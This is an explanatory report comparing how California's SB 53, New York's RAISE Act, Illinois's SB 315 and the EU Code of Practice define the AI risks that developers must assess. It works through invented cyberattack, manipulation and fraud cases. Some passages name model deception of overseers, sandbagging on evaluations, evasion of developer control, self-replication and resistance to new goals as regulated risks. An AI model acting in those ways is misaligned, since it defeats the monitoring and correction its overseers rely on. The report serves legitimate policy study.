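# How Laws, Codes and Institutions Decide Which AI Risks Get Assessed

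## What a risk-domain list is and how it decides what gets tested

Developers of advanced AI models test them for dangers before release. No one can test for everything that could go wrong, so laws, codes of practice, government mandates and company policies list the kinds of harm that testers should look for. Each listed area of possible harm, such as biological weapons or cyberattack, is a *risk domain*, and a document's set of domains is its *domain list*. Most of these lists concern *general-purpose AI models*, which can perform a wide range of tasks and which companies build into many products.

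Specialists may spend several weeks testing a risk domain if it is on a list. Otherwise, it is tested only if someone at the developer or an outside researcher decides to test it.

### Harms, capabilities and tendencies

Article 3 of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on AI, defines *risk* as the probability that a harm will occur combined with the severity of that harm. A *hazard* is the source of a harm. *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems* (Irigoyen, Daza and colleagues, 2026) divides assessment into identification, which finds the hazards, and analysis, which estimates how likely and how severe the harm is. A domain list mainly affects identification, because it determines which hazards are then analysed.

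Cyberattack is the example used from here on. The hazard is a model that can find and exploit software flaws, and the harm is a hospital losing its records or a region losing power. The risk depends on how likely that harm is and how bad it would be.

A *capability* is something a model can do when a user asks for it or works to extract it, and a *propensity* is something a model tends to do. A *model evaluation* is a structured test of either. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice ("the Code") gives examples of evaluation methods in its safety chapter, available on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page. They include question-and-answer sets, red-teaming (testers play the attacker) and human uplift studies, which typically compare what people achieve with and without the model's help.

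Drafters can describe the same danger as a harm, a capability or a tendency. For an engineered epidemic, "mass deaths" is a harm, "skill in virology" is a capability, and a model's "habit of deceiving its overseers" is a tendency that could let the first two go unnoticed. Cyberattacks can also be described in all three ways. California's SB 53, a state law on the most advanced models, starts from the harm. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) sets a minimum number of casualties or amount of property damage, then specifies the model conduct that must be involved. The Code's appendix on sources of risk lists "offensive cyber capabilities" under capabilities and "lawlessness", meaning conduct without reasonable regard to legal duties, under propensities, or tendencies. Deception is in both lists, as something a model can do and as something it may tend to do.

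Whether a list names a capability, a tendency or an amount of damage affects how the risk is tested. To measure a capability, testers can give the model a vulnerable computer system and count how often it breaks in. A tendency is harder to measure because testers have to see what the model does unprompted, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently. The Code's definition of deception covers a model that detects an evaluation and deliberately underperforms. Testers can't measure a billion dollars of damage in a laboratory, so someone has to estimate the chain of events that would lead to it.

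A list of harms tends to turn back into a list of capabilities once testing starts. For example, the drafters of California's SB 53 merged a separate definition of "dangerous capabilities" into the definition of "catastrophic risk", according to a State Assembly committee analysis. But the enacted law still requires large developers to describe the thresholds they use to judge whether a model has capabilities that could pose such a risk.

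### From a named domain to a test

The Code requires every signatory to assess four risks, one of which is cyber offence. It describes this as the risk of enabling large-scale, sophisticated attacks, for instance by lowering the barriers for malicious actors or automating the discovery of vulnerabilities.

The developer first writes *risk scenarios*, which describe how the danger might come about. For example, a criminal group of modest skill might use the model to find an unpatched flaw in hospital software, then to write a program that exploits it. The scenario specifies an attacker, a target and a set of tools.

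The developer writes the scenario, which then shapes the evaluation. Under the Code, testers must get at least as much out of the model as the scenario's attackers could, which may mean giving it extra tools, more computing time or further training. A scenario with amateur attackers therefore justifies a weaker test than one with a well-funded professional team. Testers also need access, where appropriate, to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards.

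The developer then compares the results with thresholds, which the Code calls *systemic risk tiers*. These must be measurable and refer to capabilities, and at least one must lie above anything the model has reached. For cyberattack, a tier might be the ability to carry out a complete intrusion into a defended network without human help. The developer adds a safety margin and decides whether the risk is acceptable. If it is not, the developer must hold back or add safeguards. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that fixing tiers in advance stops a company from relaxing its tolerance just before a launch, although the company still picks the level. Tiers are compulsory for the four named risks. For any other risk it identifies, the developer may use different criteria if tiers do not suit, so a named domain is held to a stricter standard as well as being guaranteed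 assessment.

The last step is to assign staff and money. The Code requires evaluation teams with expertise in the domain, and its indicative qualifications include a doctorate or three years of relevant work. It treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for an evaluation under most risks and methods, so listing "cyber offence" in an appendix leads to about a month of skilled work when a developer runs a full assessment. Teams must also have enough computing power to repeat their runs and enough engineers to catch software bugs that would make the model look weaker than it is. Unless an exemption applies, qualified outside evaluators must test the model too.

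California's process is shorter and leaves more to the company. SB 53 names the danger and requires each large developer to write, publish and follow its own framework of thresholds and safeguards. According to a California State Assembly analysis of an earlier version, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these plans". How thoroughly anyone tests a model for cyberattack risk in California therefore depends largely on its developer's framework.

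A risk-domain list can name a risk without saying how to test for it. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) counts at least 74 published classifications of AI risk and argues that almost all of them only list risks. Galdon Clavell and her colleagues, who work for the audit firm Eticas, follow one risk, leakage of personal information, from naming it to grading a model on it. They use data from a public benchmark run on an early version of GPT-4, which put an email address in the model's context and measured how often the model repeated it. The model leaked the address in 0% of trials when the prompt contained no example of disclosure, 51% with one example and 84% with three. Eticas's scale converts those rates into severities of 1, 4 and 5 out of 5, and the worst result sets the grade, which is E on a scale from A to E.

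Much of that grade rests on judgement. The top severity begins at a leakage rate of 60% for information that a user has just supplied, but at 30% for information that the model memorised in training, because the person affected doesn't know about the exposure. The paper presents these cut-offs as a first calibration, and the firm keeps most of its other cut-offs private. Its taxonomy also names a third route, leakage between different customers of one system. The entry has no test for this route yet, so an auditor could truthfully report that the list covers the risk even though nobody measures it.

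The largest developers had such gaps too, at least in mid-2025. CSET cited a review in which fewer than half of the firms reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as biological or cyber terrorism, even though these risks were well known.

### Who writes the lists and whom they bind

Five kinds of document carry domain lists, and they differ a good deal in force.

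A *statute* comes from a legislature and binds every company within its scope. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) recounts that California's SB 53 followed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed. SB 53 places its heaviest duties on developers of *frontier models* (general-purpose models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations) with annual revenue above $500 million. The state's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation. For the smallest of these developers, the maximum penalty for one violation is just under 0.2% of annual revenue, so the publicity of a lawsuit may worry the company more than the fine.

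A *code of practice* translates a statute's general duties into steps. Independent experts prepared the EU's Code and the Commission's AI Office published it, according to Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* (2025). The Code binds only the companies that sign it and has no penalty of its own. Companies that don't sign, as Meta announced it would not, must still satisfy the Act by some other means. It is less clear how far signing helps a company show compliance. CSET describes a "presumption of conformity", under which regulators take adherence to the Code as proof of compliance. But according to the Code's stated objectives, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The second reading is safer because it is the Code's own wording.

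A *ministerial mandate* is an instruction from a government to its own officials. Some mandates set which dangers a *testing institute*, a public body that evaluates advanced models, must study. These mandates place no duty on developers. The experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter noted that the UK AI Security Institute has no regulation to enforce, so it has no grounds to fine a company. Mandates can still be enforced within government. Irigoyen and colleagues describe a Canadian directive, in force since 2019, that requires an impact assessment before a federal project automates decisions about people. The Treasury Board can suspend projects that do not comply.

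*Standards and catalogues* come from standards bodies, universities, audit firms and expert panels. The AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is voluntary. Companies can seek certification under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. According to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) is a research review commissioned by the UK government and led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) reports that more than 100 experts took part. None of these documents carries a penalty, but the statute SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they incorporate national and international standards into their frameworks.

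A *company safety framework* is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when a model reaches a threshold. On its own, the framework binds only the developer that wrote it. But under California's SB 53, a large developer now breaks the law if it violates its own framework, which gives cautious companies a reason to promise less.

Lists also pass from one kind of document to another. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a template that any developer could adapt. It draws mainly on the Code's safety chapter, and an earlier edition uses the four EU risks as the headings of its first part, with cyber offence first. METR does not present the template as its ideal framework, but a company that adapts it starts from the EU's list.

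### Four designs for a list

An *enumerated list* is complete as written, so a risk that is not on it creates no duty. California's definition is a list of this kind. Its cyberattack item covers an attack that a model carries out with no meaningful human oversight. On a plain reading, an attack that a person directs step by step, using the model as a tool, falls outside that item however much damage it does. Developers can be certain what the law requires of them, but the list covers a danger only if the legislature foresaw it correctly.

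A *catch-all clause* is an item at the end of a list that covers unnamed harms of comparable severity. If California's list had ended with "or any other conduct that could cause similar harm", it would probably have covered the human-directed attack. The Code has a small clause of this type in its list of capabilities, which includes chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities and "other such weapon acquisition or proliferation capabilities". The drawback of such clauses is that people can argue over what counts as similar.

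The Code as a whole follows a third design, a *mandatory minimum with an open search*. Every signatory must assess the four named risks. Each must also consider broad types of risk, such as risks to public health or fundamental rights, and identify further dangers its own model poses. Cyberattack is in the minimum, so every signatory must include it at the identification stage. A danger outside the minimum gets a full assessment only if the developer finds it and accepts that it meets the Act's definition of *systemic risk*.

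That definition comes close to the fourth design, a purely *open-ended duty*, which requires a search for risks that the text does not name. The operative articles of the AI Act require providers of the most capable models to assess and mitigate systemic risks. Article 3 defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to the most advanced capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale. It mentions the interests at stake, among them public security, but no domains. Without the Code, a provider would have to work out for itself that cyberattack fits the description, and a regulator who disagreed would have to argue from the same abstract words. CSET called the Act's requirements relatively vague on this point and described the Code as the way to fill them in.

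### Timeline, 2023 to late 2026

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | NIST publishes its AI Risk Management Framework | Galdon Clavell and colleagues |
| 2023 | China introduces interim measures on generative AI services | Irigoyen and colleagues |
| 2023 | The UK hosts the AI Safety Summit | IISD |
| July 2024 | NIST adds a profile for generative AI | Galdon Clavell and colleagues |
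| August 2024 | The EU AI Act enters into force | Galdon Clavell and colleagues |
| 2024 | California's governor vetoes SB 1047 | Goodwin |
| 10 July 2025 | The EU publishes the final Code | Latham & Watkins |
| 2 August 2025 | The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models take effect | CSET |
| September 2025 | China releases version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework | Galdon Clavell and colleagues |
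| 29 September 2025 | California's governor signs SB 53 | Goodwin |
| 1 January 2026 | SB 53 takes effect | Goodwin |
| 3 February 2026 | The second International AI Safety Report appears | AAP |
| By 1 January 2027 | California's Department of Technology owes its first recommendations on updating SB 53's definitions of frontier models and developers | AGORA |

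## Catastrophic risk in the laws of California, New York and Illinois

California, New York and Illinois have laws regulating the developers of frontier models. California's SB 53 is in force, and the other two take effect in January 2027. Each law attaches its main duties to one defined term, *catastrophic risk*, so the definition determines much of what developers must assess. In California, the term sets the scope of large developers' frameworks, the assessment summaries they publish when they release a model, and the regular summaries they send to the state's Office of Emergency Services about models they use internally.

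### The parts of California's definition

A danger must meet several conditions at once, as AGORA's copy of the act shows. The risk must be foreseeable and material. The developer's work on the model, or its storage, use or deployment of the model, must materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. That harm must arise from a single incident, and in that incident the model must do at least one of these things:

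- give expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- act with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision, in a way that is either a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The laws count deaths and serious injuries together, so an incident with 40 people dead and 12 seriously injured meets the casualty threshold, with a total of 52. They don't combine casualties with property damage, so an incident with 48 casualties and $900 million in damage meets neither threshold.

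"Property" includes intangible property, so stolen money and destroyed data probably count. It is less clear whether lost business does. If an attack shuts a factory for a month but leaves its machines intact, a developer could argue that the lost income doesn't count. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators, at one point describes the bill as covering damage to "rights in money or property", but the enacted text has only "property".

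The condition about human oversight applies to cyberattacks as well as to the four crimes. The codified version on Counsel Stack has the same sentence structure as the act, so this is not a copying error. The weapons item, by contrast, covers help that a model gives to a person. The definition therefore includes a model that helps a terrorist make a nerve agent, but not one that helps a hacker attack a power grid.

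The narrow reading of the act, which excludes the hacker's case, is the better one. The text does not specify whose oversight matters, and a hacker who picks the targets and corrects the model's mistakes is supervising it in the ordinary sense. An attorney general could still argue for a broader reading. The act's findings name "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking" as a concern and mention malicious use as well as malfunction, and a closing provision requires courts to construe the act liberally. The attorney general could also argue that a criminal's supervision is not "meaningful oversight", since "meaningful" suggests someone who would stop a harm. Intermediate cases remain uncertain, such as an attacker who sets a goal, leaves, and checks on the model two days later, because the act defines neither "meaningful" nor "cyberattack".

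Evading control also counts as a catastrophic risk only if it could cause mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage. Developers must, however, report some smaller events to the state as *critical safety incidents*, including a loss of control that injures just one person. They must also report a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. California may therefore receive a report of a kind of accident that no developer had to assess beforehand.

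### What the exclusions remove

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from information that is publicly accessible "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model. If a model repeats a toxin recipe printed in a textbook, the developer can leave that risk out of its assessment. The committee's analysis gives an example of a risk that is still covered. A search engine can point someone to material on deadly pathogens, but a frontier model can combine that material and guide the person through making a new pathogen. Nobody has published that guidance, so the exclusion doesn't apply.

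The exclusion for public information is weakened by the loss of a phrase from the vetoed predecessor, SB 1047, which excluded only information that "an ordinary person" could reasonably get elsewhere. Without that phrase, a document in an obscure archive arguably counts as public, even though finding it may be the help an attacker needs from a model.

The definition also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, which would include a lawful military operation. This exclusion does not cover state or foreign governments. Another excludes harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. This mostly repeats the main definition, but it gives developers some reassurance when other companies build products on their models.

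A fall in the value of shares does not count as property damage. If an attack destroys $300 million of equipment and the victim's market value drops by $5 billion, only the $300 million counts under the statute. Without this rule, bad news about one large listed company could be enough to reach the billion-dollar threshold.

The committee lists the exclusions for public information, federal activity and share values among the amendments that narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns. The same amendments removed independent audits, which would have begun in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

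### The longer list in SB 1047

SB 1047 used the term *critical harm*. Its text, in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), first lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons that cause mass casualties, then cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that cause mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. The cyberattack item applied whether the model carried out the attack itself or provided "precise instructions" for it, so it would have covered the hacker coached by an AI. The drafters of SB 53 had this wording available and did not use it, which is another reason to read the newer law's cyberattack item narrowly.

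The next item in SB 1047 dealt with models that act with "limited" human oversight and cause damage on the same scale. It covered any crime in California's Penal Code that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence. SB 53 lists only murder, assault, extortion and theft, which leaves out arson. If a model running a warehouse's robots with no one watching burned down $2 billion of property and hurt nobody, the developer could argue that no listed crime had occurred. The same fire would probably count as a cyberattack if the model had started it by hacking the building's controls.

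SB 1047 had a catch-all clause for "other grave harms to public safety and security" of comparable severity, and SB 53 has no equivalent. The SB 1047 clause was there throughout the bill's life. An early analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee includes "other comparably severe threats", and the June 2024 version in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) has nearly the final wording. Inside Global Tech's summary of the later bill also includes the clause.

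SB 53's definition is broader than SB 1047's in some respects and narrower in others. SB 1047 counted cyberattacks only if they hit critical infrastructure, and SB 53 drops that limit. SB 53 also lists evasion of control separately and replaces the undefined phrase "mass casualties" with a number. But it narrows the definition by doubling the property threshold and adding the single-incident rule. The June 2024 version of SB 1047 had expressly let cyber damage accumulate over "multiple related incidents", and the later text referred to a "series of cyberattacks".

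Governor Gavin Newsom's veto does not explain why the catch-all was dropped. In the passages the committee quotes, he objects that the bill singled out large, expensive models and ignored whether a system is used in high-risk settings, but he does not object to the list of harms. After the veto he appointed a working group, led by Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, which advised legislators to concentrate on *marginal risk*, the danger a model adds beyond what search engines and other earlier technology already made possible.

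The committee says SB 53's list applies this advice. It argues that each item represents a capability that used to require expert knowledge. That description fits weapons and cyberattacks well. The committee cites an MIT classroom exercise in which students used chatbots to identify four potential pandemic pathogens within an hour and obtained detailed protocols for making them. It also cites a 2022 experiment in which a modified drug-discovery system generated 40,000 potential chemical warfare agents in six hours. Neither experiment produced a weapon, but both are relevant to what a model adds to a person's own knowledge.

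Assault and theft have never required an expert, and the committee gives a different reason for including them, which is that a model can now act with little or no human prompting. That reason is sound enough, but it would also justify including other crimes.

Marginal risk also doesn't explain why manipulation is missing. The same analysis treats it as a serious malicious use of frontier models. It cites research in which chatbots were more persuasive than people, especially when they had personal information about their targets. It also cites an experiment in which researchers secretly used chatbots posing as real people to try to change Reddit users' minds. If earlier technology could not provide this kind of personalized persuasion, manipulation passes the committee's own test.

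### New York changes its definition and Illinois adds audits

In 2025, New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which used SB 1047's term "critical harm" and set a threshold of 100 people. The California committee found that the bill and SB 53 defined the relevant risks similarly, although New York's penalties reached $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for repeats. According to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments (S 8828)*, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 and, on March 27, 2026, signed an amendment that brought the act closer to California's law, reduced its penalties and applied it to fewer developers.

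The amendment repeals the original article and replaces it with a new one, according to the bill text from the New York State Senate. The new article uses the term "catastrophic risk", and its reportable incidents, as worded in IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, closely follow California's. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) has a separate section on loss of equity, as California's law does. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes shared definitions and thresholds across the three states, so New York's threshold is now very probably California's "more than 50". If so, the amendment extended the law to smaller disasters, even though it relaxed the law in most other ways.

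The definition of catastrophic risk in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) repeats California's almost word for word, including the exclusions and the rule on share values. Illinois legislators neither added a domain nor restored the catch-all clause. Governor JB Pritzker signed the act on July 6, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

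Illinois adds an annual independent audit. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that New York's bill also included an audit requirement at first, but it was removed. Under the Illinois law, each large developer must hire an auditor starting January 1, 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. The developer and auditor cannot have a financial interest in each other, and the developer cannot make payment depend on the audit's result. The auditor must have experience working with people who have expertise in frontier model safety, and is allowed to see unredacted documents.

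Morrison Foerster calls these "safety audits of frontier AI models", which suggests more than the act requires. The auditor checks compliance only with the section on frameworks, release reports and truthful statements. The audit report must state whether the developer has substantially complied, describe any material deviations, and assess the developer's internal controls, including whether senior staff have the authority to carry out the framework. The act does not require the auditor to test a model or judge whether the developer's thresholds are sensible.

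The audit can still be fairly thorough, because the section requires developers to follow their own frameworks. If a company promised to test whether its model can attack networks on its own and then skipped the test, the auditor should find out. But the act defines a framework as a set of protocols for catastrophic risks. If a company's published policy also promises tests for political manipulation, an auditor could reasonably treat that part as outside the statutory framework and not check it. The audit thus makes companies more likely to assess the listed risks properly, but does little to improve how they assess other risks.

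### Four cases

The following invented cases apply the California and Illinois definition to specific numbers, with SB 1047 for comparison. New York's results should be the same if its definition matches.

| Case | Harm | California and Illinois | SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackers direct a model's attack on a power company | 70 deaths, $1.4 billion in damage | Outside | Inside |
| A model carries out the same attack alone | 70 deaths, $1.4 billion in damage | Inside | Inside |
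| A model spreads false medical advice | 400 deaths | Probably outside | Probably inside |
| A model defrauds 2.4 million people of $500 each | $1.2 billion in losses | Uncertain | Inside |

In the first case, four criminals use a frontier model to find a flaw in a power company's software and write a program to exploit it. They choose each target and approve each step. Backup generators fail at several hospitals, and 70 patients die. The harm is large enough and comes from a single incident, but people supervised the attack. The item on evading control is also a poor fit. If the criminals tricked the model into ignoring its safeguards, they got around the developer's control themselves, and the model did what they wanted.

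Now suppose that one person gives the model hacking tools, tells it to disrupt the power company, and does not check on it for three days. The model selects the targets and runs the attack. The case meets the definition because no one exercised meaningful oversight. It would not meet the definition if the attack caused 45 deaths and $800 million in damage, and a fall in the power company's share price would not change that.

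The difference between these two cases may be smaller in practice, because a developer that tests whether its model can break into a network on its own also learns a good deal about how much the model could help a hacker. But the state definition still gives developers no reason to run uplift studies for cyberattacks, which would show how far a model can raise an amateur's abilities.

Manipulation has no such overlap. In the third case, a model runs thousands of social media accounts during a disease outbreak and persuades many people to refuse a treatment that works. Over two months, 400 of them die. The deaths easily exceed the casualty threshold, but persuading people to make a bad medical decision is not a cyberattack, and prosecutors would struggle to call it murder or assault. It is also doubtful that two months of posts count as a single incident. An election campaign based on lies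 would not even meet the threshold for casualties or property damage, since a distorted vote involves neither. SB 1047's catch-all would probably have covered the 400 deaths as a grave harm to public safety, but it would have been less certain to cover the election.

The fourth case depends on what counts as one incident. A model poses as a bank's fraud department and, with no one supervising it, talks 2.4 million customers into sending it $500 each. This is theft by false pretense, which the definition names, and the losses come to $1.2 billion. The case falls within the definition if the whole operation is one incident, but not if each call is a separate incident, because the largest loss would then be $500, far below the $1 billion threshold. The better argument is that one automated operation is one incident, particularly if it runs from one system over a few days. That argument is weaker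 if the thefts take a year and several unconnected groups run their own copies of the model. Under SB 1047, the total would have been enough, because its item on crimes had no single-incident rule.

The last case would fall clearly outside SB 53 if the losses came from error rather than theft. Suppose 10,000 companies use a model for bookkeeping and its mistakes cost them $120,000 each, again a total of $1.2 billion. SB 53 addresses sudden disasters and mostly leaves out slow, scattered losses, even when they are just as large.

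### The argument for a short list and the critics' answer

The first argument for a closed definition is legal certainty. A company needs to know before it trains a model what it will have to assess, and it can't learn that from the phrase "other grave harms". In the comments under the *Guide to SB 1047*, one person argued that judges could easily stretch the phrase to fit whatever was politically convenient, while another offered to bet that courts would hold to the text. These are only website comments, but the worry is reasonable. Business groups complained about vagueness even in SB 53. In a joint letter, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations called for a "brightline threshold" in the bill's whistleblower rules, because researchers often disagree about what is risky.

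The second argument is that a narrow list of harms places less burden on developers. Anthropic, which supported SB 53, wrote that the bill would formalise practices that it and many other developers already followed, and would keep competition from pushing companies to cut back their safety programmes. A company that already tests for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control can comply at little extra cost. A list that also covered bias, jobs and misinformation would need different specialists and, in some cases, tests that do not exist, and it would have faced more opposition. The business groups' letter concentrated on which developers the bill covered, its penalties and its disclosure rules, and did not contest the list of harms.

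The third consideration is enforcement. In California, only the attorney general can sue. If a large developer's framework omitted biological weapons, the attorney general could easily show that in court. Under a catch-all clause, the attorney general would have to prove that the developer should have foreseen a danger not listed in the law.

Critics can reply that these arguments were stronger against SB 1047 than they are against a catch-all clause today. SB 1047 prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, so an unclear definition could have kept a product off the market. SB 53 mainly requires companies to publish their practices and follow them, and its penalties are modest. A catch-all in such a law would require a developer to write a paragraph or two on how it looks for unlisted dangers of the same size. The heaviest duties also fall only on large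 developers, which can afford the work.

The short list also provides less certainty than its supporters suggest. The terms "single incident" and "meaningful" oversight are at least as open to dispute as "comparable severity", and the fraud case above depends entirely on how "single incident" is interpreted.

The critics' more basic objection is that legislators can't list dangers they have not thought of. The committee's 2024 analysis described SB 1047 as a response to models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist", whose dangers would be hard to list completely in advance. It also quoted an open letter from current and former employees of AI companies, who counted manipulation, misinformation and the entrenchment of inequality among the serious risks, alongside loss of control. Representative Daniel Didech, who sponsored the Illinois bill in the House, told reporters that the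 harms it addresses are not theoretical, according to the Daily Herald. That is a good reason to list those harms but not to leave out others, since the California committee considered manipulation, bias and privacy violations real too.

The supporters' case is strongest for harms such as bias and job losses, which develop gradually and which other laws may handle better. It is weakest for cyberattacks directed by humans. Developers already have people who can test for these attacks, the damage is easy to count, and SB 1047 had workable language for them, so covering them again would create little uncertainty or expense.

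## Four mandatory risks and an open search in the EU Code of Practice

Companies that sign the EU Code of Practice must assess their most advanced models for the risk that a hacker could use one to attack a power grid. California's definition of catastrophic risk probably doesn't cover such an attack. The EU duty comes from the AI Act's general definition of systemic risk, which the Code turns into four risks that companies must assess and a search for others.

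### The definition in the Act

Article 3(65) of the Act sets three tests for a *systemic risk*. The risk must be specific to *high-impact capabilities*, meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, which runs from the company that trains a model to the companies that build products on it.

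The heavier duties apply only to providers of models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, as Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh explain in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025). This threshold is a tenth of the one in the US state laws.

*Article 55*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires these providers to evaluate their models, including by attacking them as an adversary would, and to assess and reduce possible systemic risks "at Union level". They must also report serious incidents and protect the model and its hardware from intruders.

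The Act's preamble gives examples of systemic risks in its recitals, which help regulators and courts interpret the law but impose no duties. The European Commission's *Recital 110* page first lists broad effects, such as major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, and the spread of illegal, false or discriminatory content. It then lists risks that "international approaches have so far identified", including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, offensive cyber capabilities, and problems of control. The list also covers models that copy themselves or train other models, models that interfere with critical infrastructure, bias and discrimination, disinformation, and harm to privacy. The last item is an event that sets off a chain reaction affecting up to an entire city.

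The Code makes only some of the risks in this recital compulsory to assess. CBRN, cyberattack and control are each a compulsory domain, and self-replication falls under control. Disinformation overlaps with the fourth compulsory domain, manipulation. Discrimination, privacy and chain reactions have no compulsory domain of their own, so a provider has to consider them in the open search.

### What a company gains by signing

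Thirteen independent experts wrote the Code with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, also from the Commission, lists 21 signatories to the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, and says xAI signed only the safety chapter. That chapter applies only to the few companies whose models carry systemic risk, so fewer companies must carry out these assessments than the number of signatories suggests.

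The Commission and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to show compliance. Article 55(2) grants a presumption of conformity to companies that comply with European *harmonised standards*, which are technical standards written at the Commission's request. Until such a standard exists, companies "may rely on" a code to demonstrate compliance. That is weaker than the presumption of conformity that Hacker and colleagues, like CSET, believe adherence to the Code brings. A signatory could therefore follow the Code's procedure and still, in principle, be found to have missed a systemic risk.

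Signing still has practical advantages. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the Commission's guidelines, says that the Commission will concentrate on whether signatories follow the Code and may reduce fines for those that do. Companies that don't sign can expect more requests for information. They don't have to use the Code's four domains, but they do have to look for systemic risks. A company that ignored cyberattack would have trouble defending the omission because the Commission's recital names it.

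### The two tracks of Measure 2.1

Measure 2.1 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, determines which risks a signatory assesses. The signatory searches for systemic risks and also adds four risks that the chapter has already specified.

The search begins with a list of candidates. The company compiles risks that could stem from its model and might be systemic, using five broad types from Appendix 1.1:

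- risks to public health;
- risks to safety;
- risks to public security;
- risks to fundamental rights;
- risks to society as a whole.

The appendix gives examples under these types, and signatories "will draw upon" them when they compile the list. Some are familiar from other laws, such as major accidents, discrimination, and risks to privacy and democratic processes. The appendix also lists child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent, along with concerns that rarely appear in safety policies, including non-human welfare, economic security and the concentration of power.

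At this stage, the company must consider research and data that do not depend on any particular model, what it knows about its own model and similar ones, and reports of serious incidents and near misses. It must also consider relevant information from the AI Office, the independent scientific panel that advises the office, or other bodies that the office endorses for this purpose.

Next, the company analyses each candidate's nature and sources. Appendix 1.2 repeats the three tests in Article 3(65) as *essential characteristics*. It adds six *contributing characteristics*, which make a risk more likely to count as systemic but are not required. The risk may grow with the model's capabilities, grow with the model's reach, develop faster than anyone can respond, set off other risks, be hard to reverse, or allow a few people or events to cause disproportionate harm.

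Appendix 1.3 lists possible sources of risk, including 14 capabilities, 10 propensities, and 13 *affordances* and other factors. This last group concerns a model's circumstances more than the model itself, such as its access to tools, its number of users, and how easily someone could remove its safeguards. The lists are not exhaustive, and finding a listed source in a model does not by itself establish a systemic risk. For example, a company that finds "discriminatory bias", one of the listed propensities, still has to decide whether the resulting harm is systemic.

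In the final step of the first track, the company identifies which candidates are systemic risks. Those move on to the full assessment, together with the four from Appendix 1.4:

| Specified risk | What it covers | Further detail in the Code |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Enabling chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents | Includes significantly lowering barriers for malicious actors, or significantly raising the impact they can achieve, at any stage from design to use of a weapon or material |
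| Loss of control | "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" | May come from misalignment, self-replication, self-improvement, deception, power-seeking, resistance to new goals, reasoning about itself, or building and improving AI autonomously |
| Cyber offence | Enabling "large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks, including on critical systems" | Includes the same two effects for attackers, for example through automated discovery of vulnerabilities, writing exploits, or scaling up attacks |
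| Harmful manipulation | Enabling "the strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers, by persuasion, deception or personalised targeting | Includes significantly enhancing those methods, particularly over several exchanges and where people can't reasonably detect the influence |

The Code's glossary defines "includes" as introducing a required minimum, to which further items can be added. A signatory therefore can't limit its assessment of cyber offence to attacks that a model runs alone, because the minimum also covers help that lowers the barriers for human attackers. California's definition does allow that narrower assessment.

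None of the four entries sets a minimum number of deaths or amount of damage. The case of false medical advice in the previous section was probably outside California's definition, but it fits harmful manipulation well because someone is distorting the beliefs of a large population. The company would have to consider the danger even if nobody had died yet.

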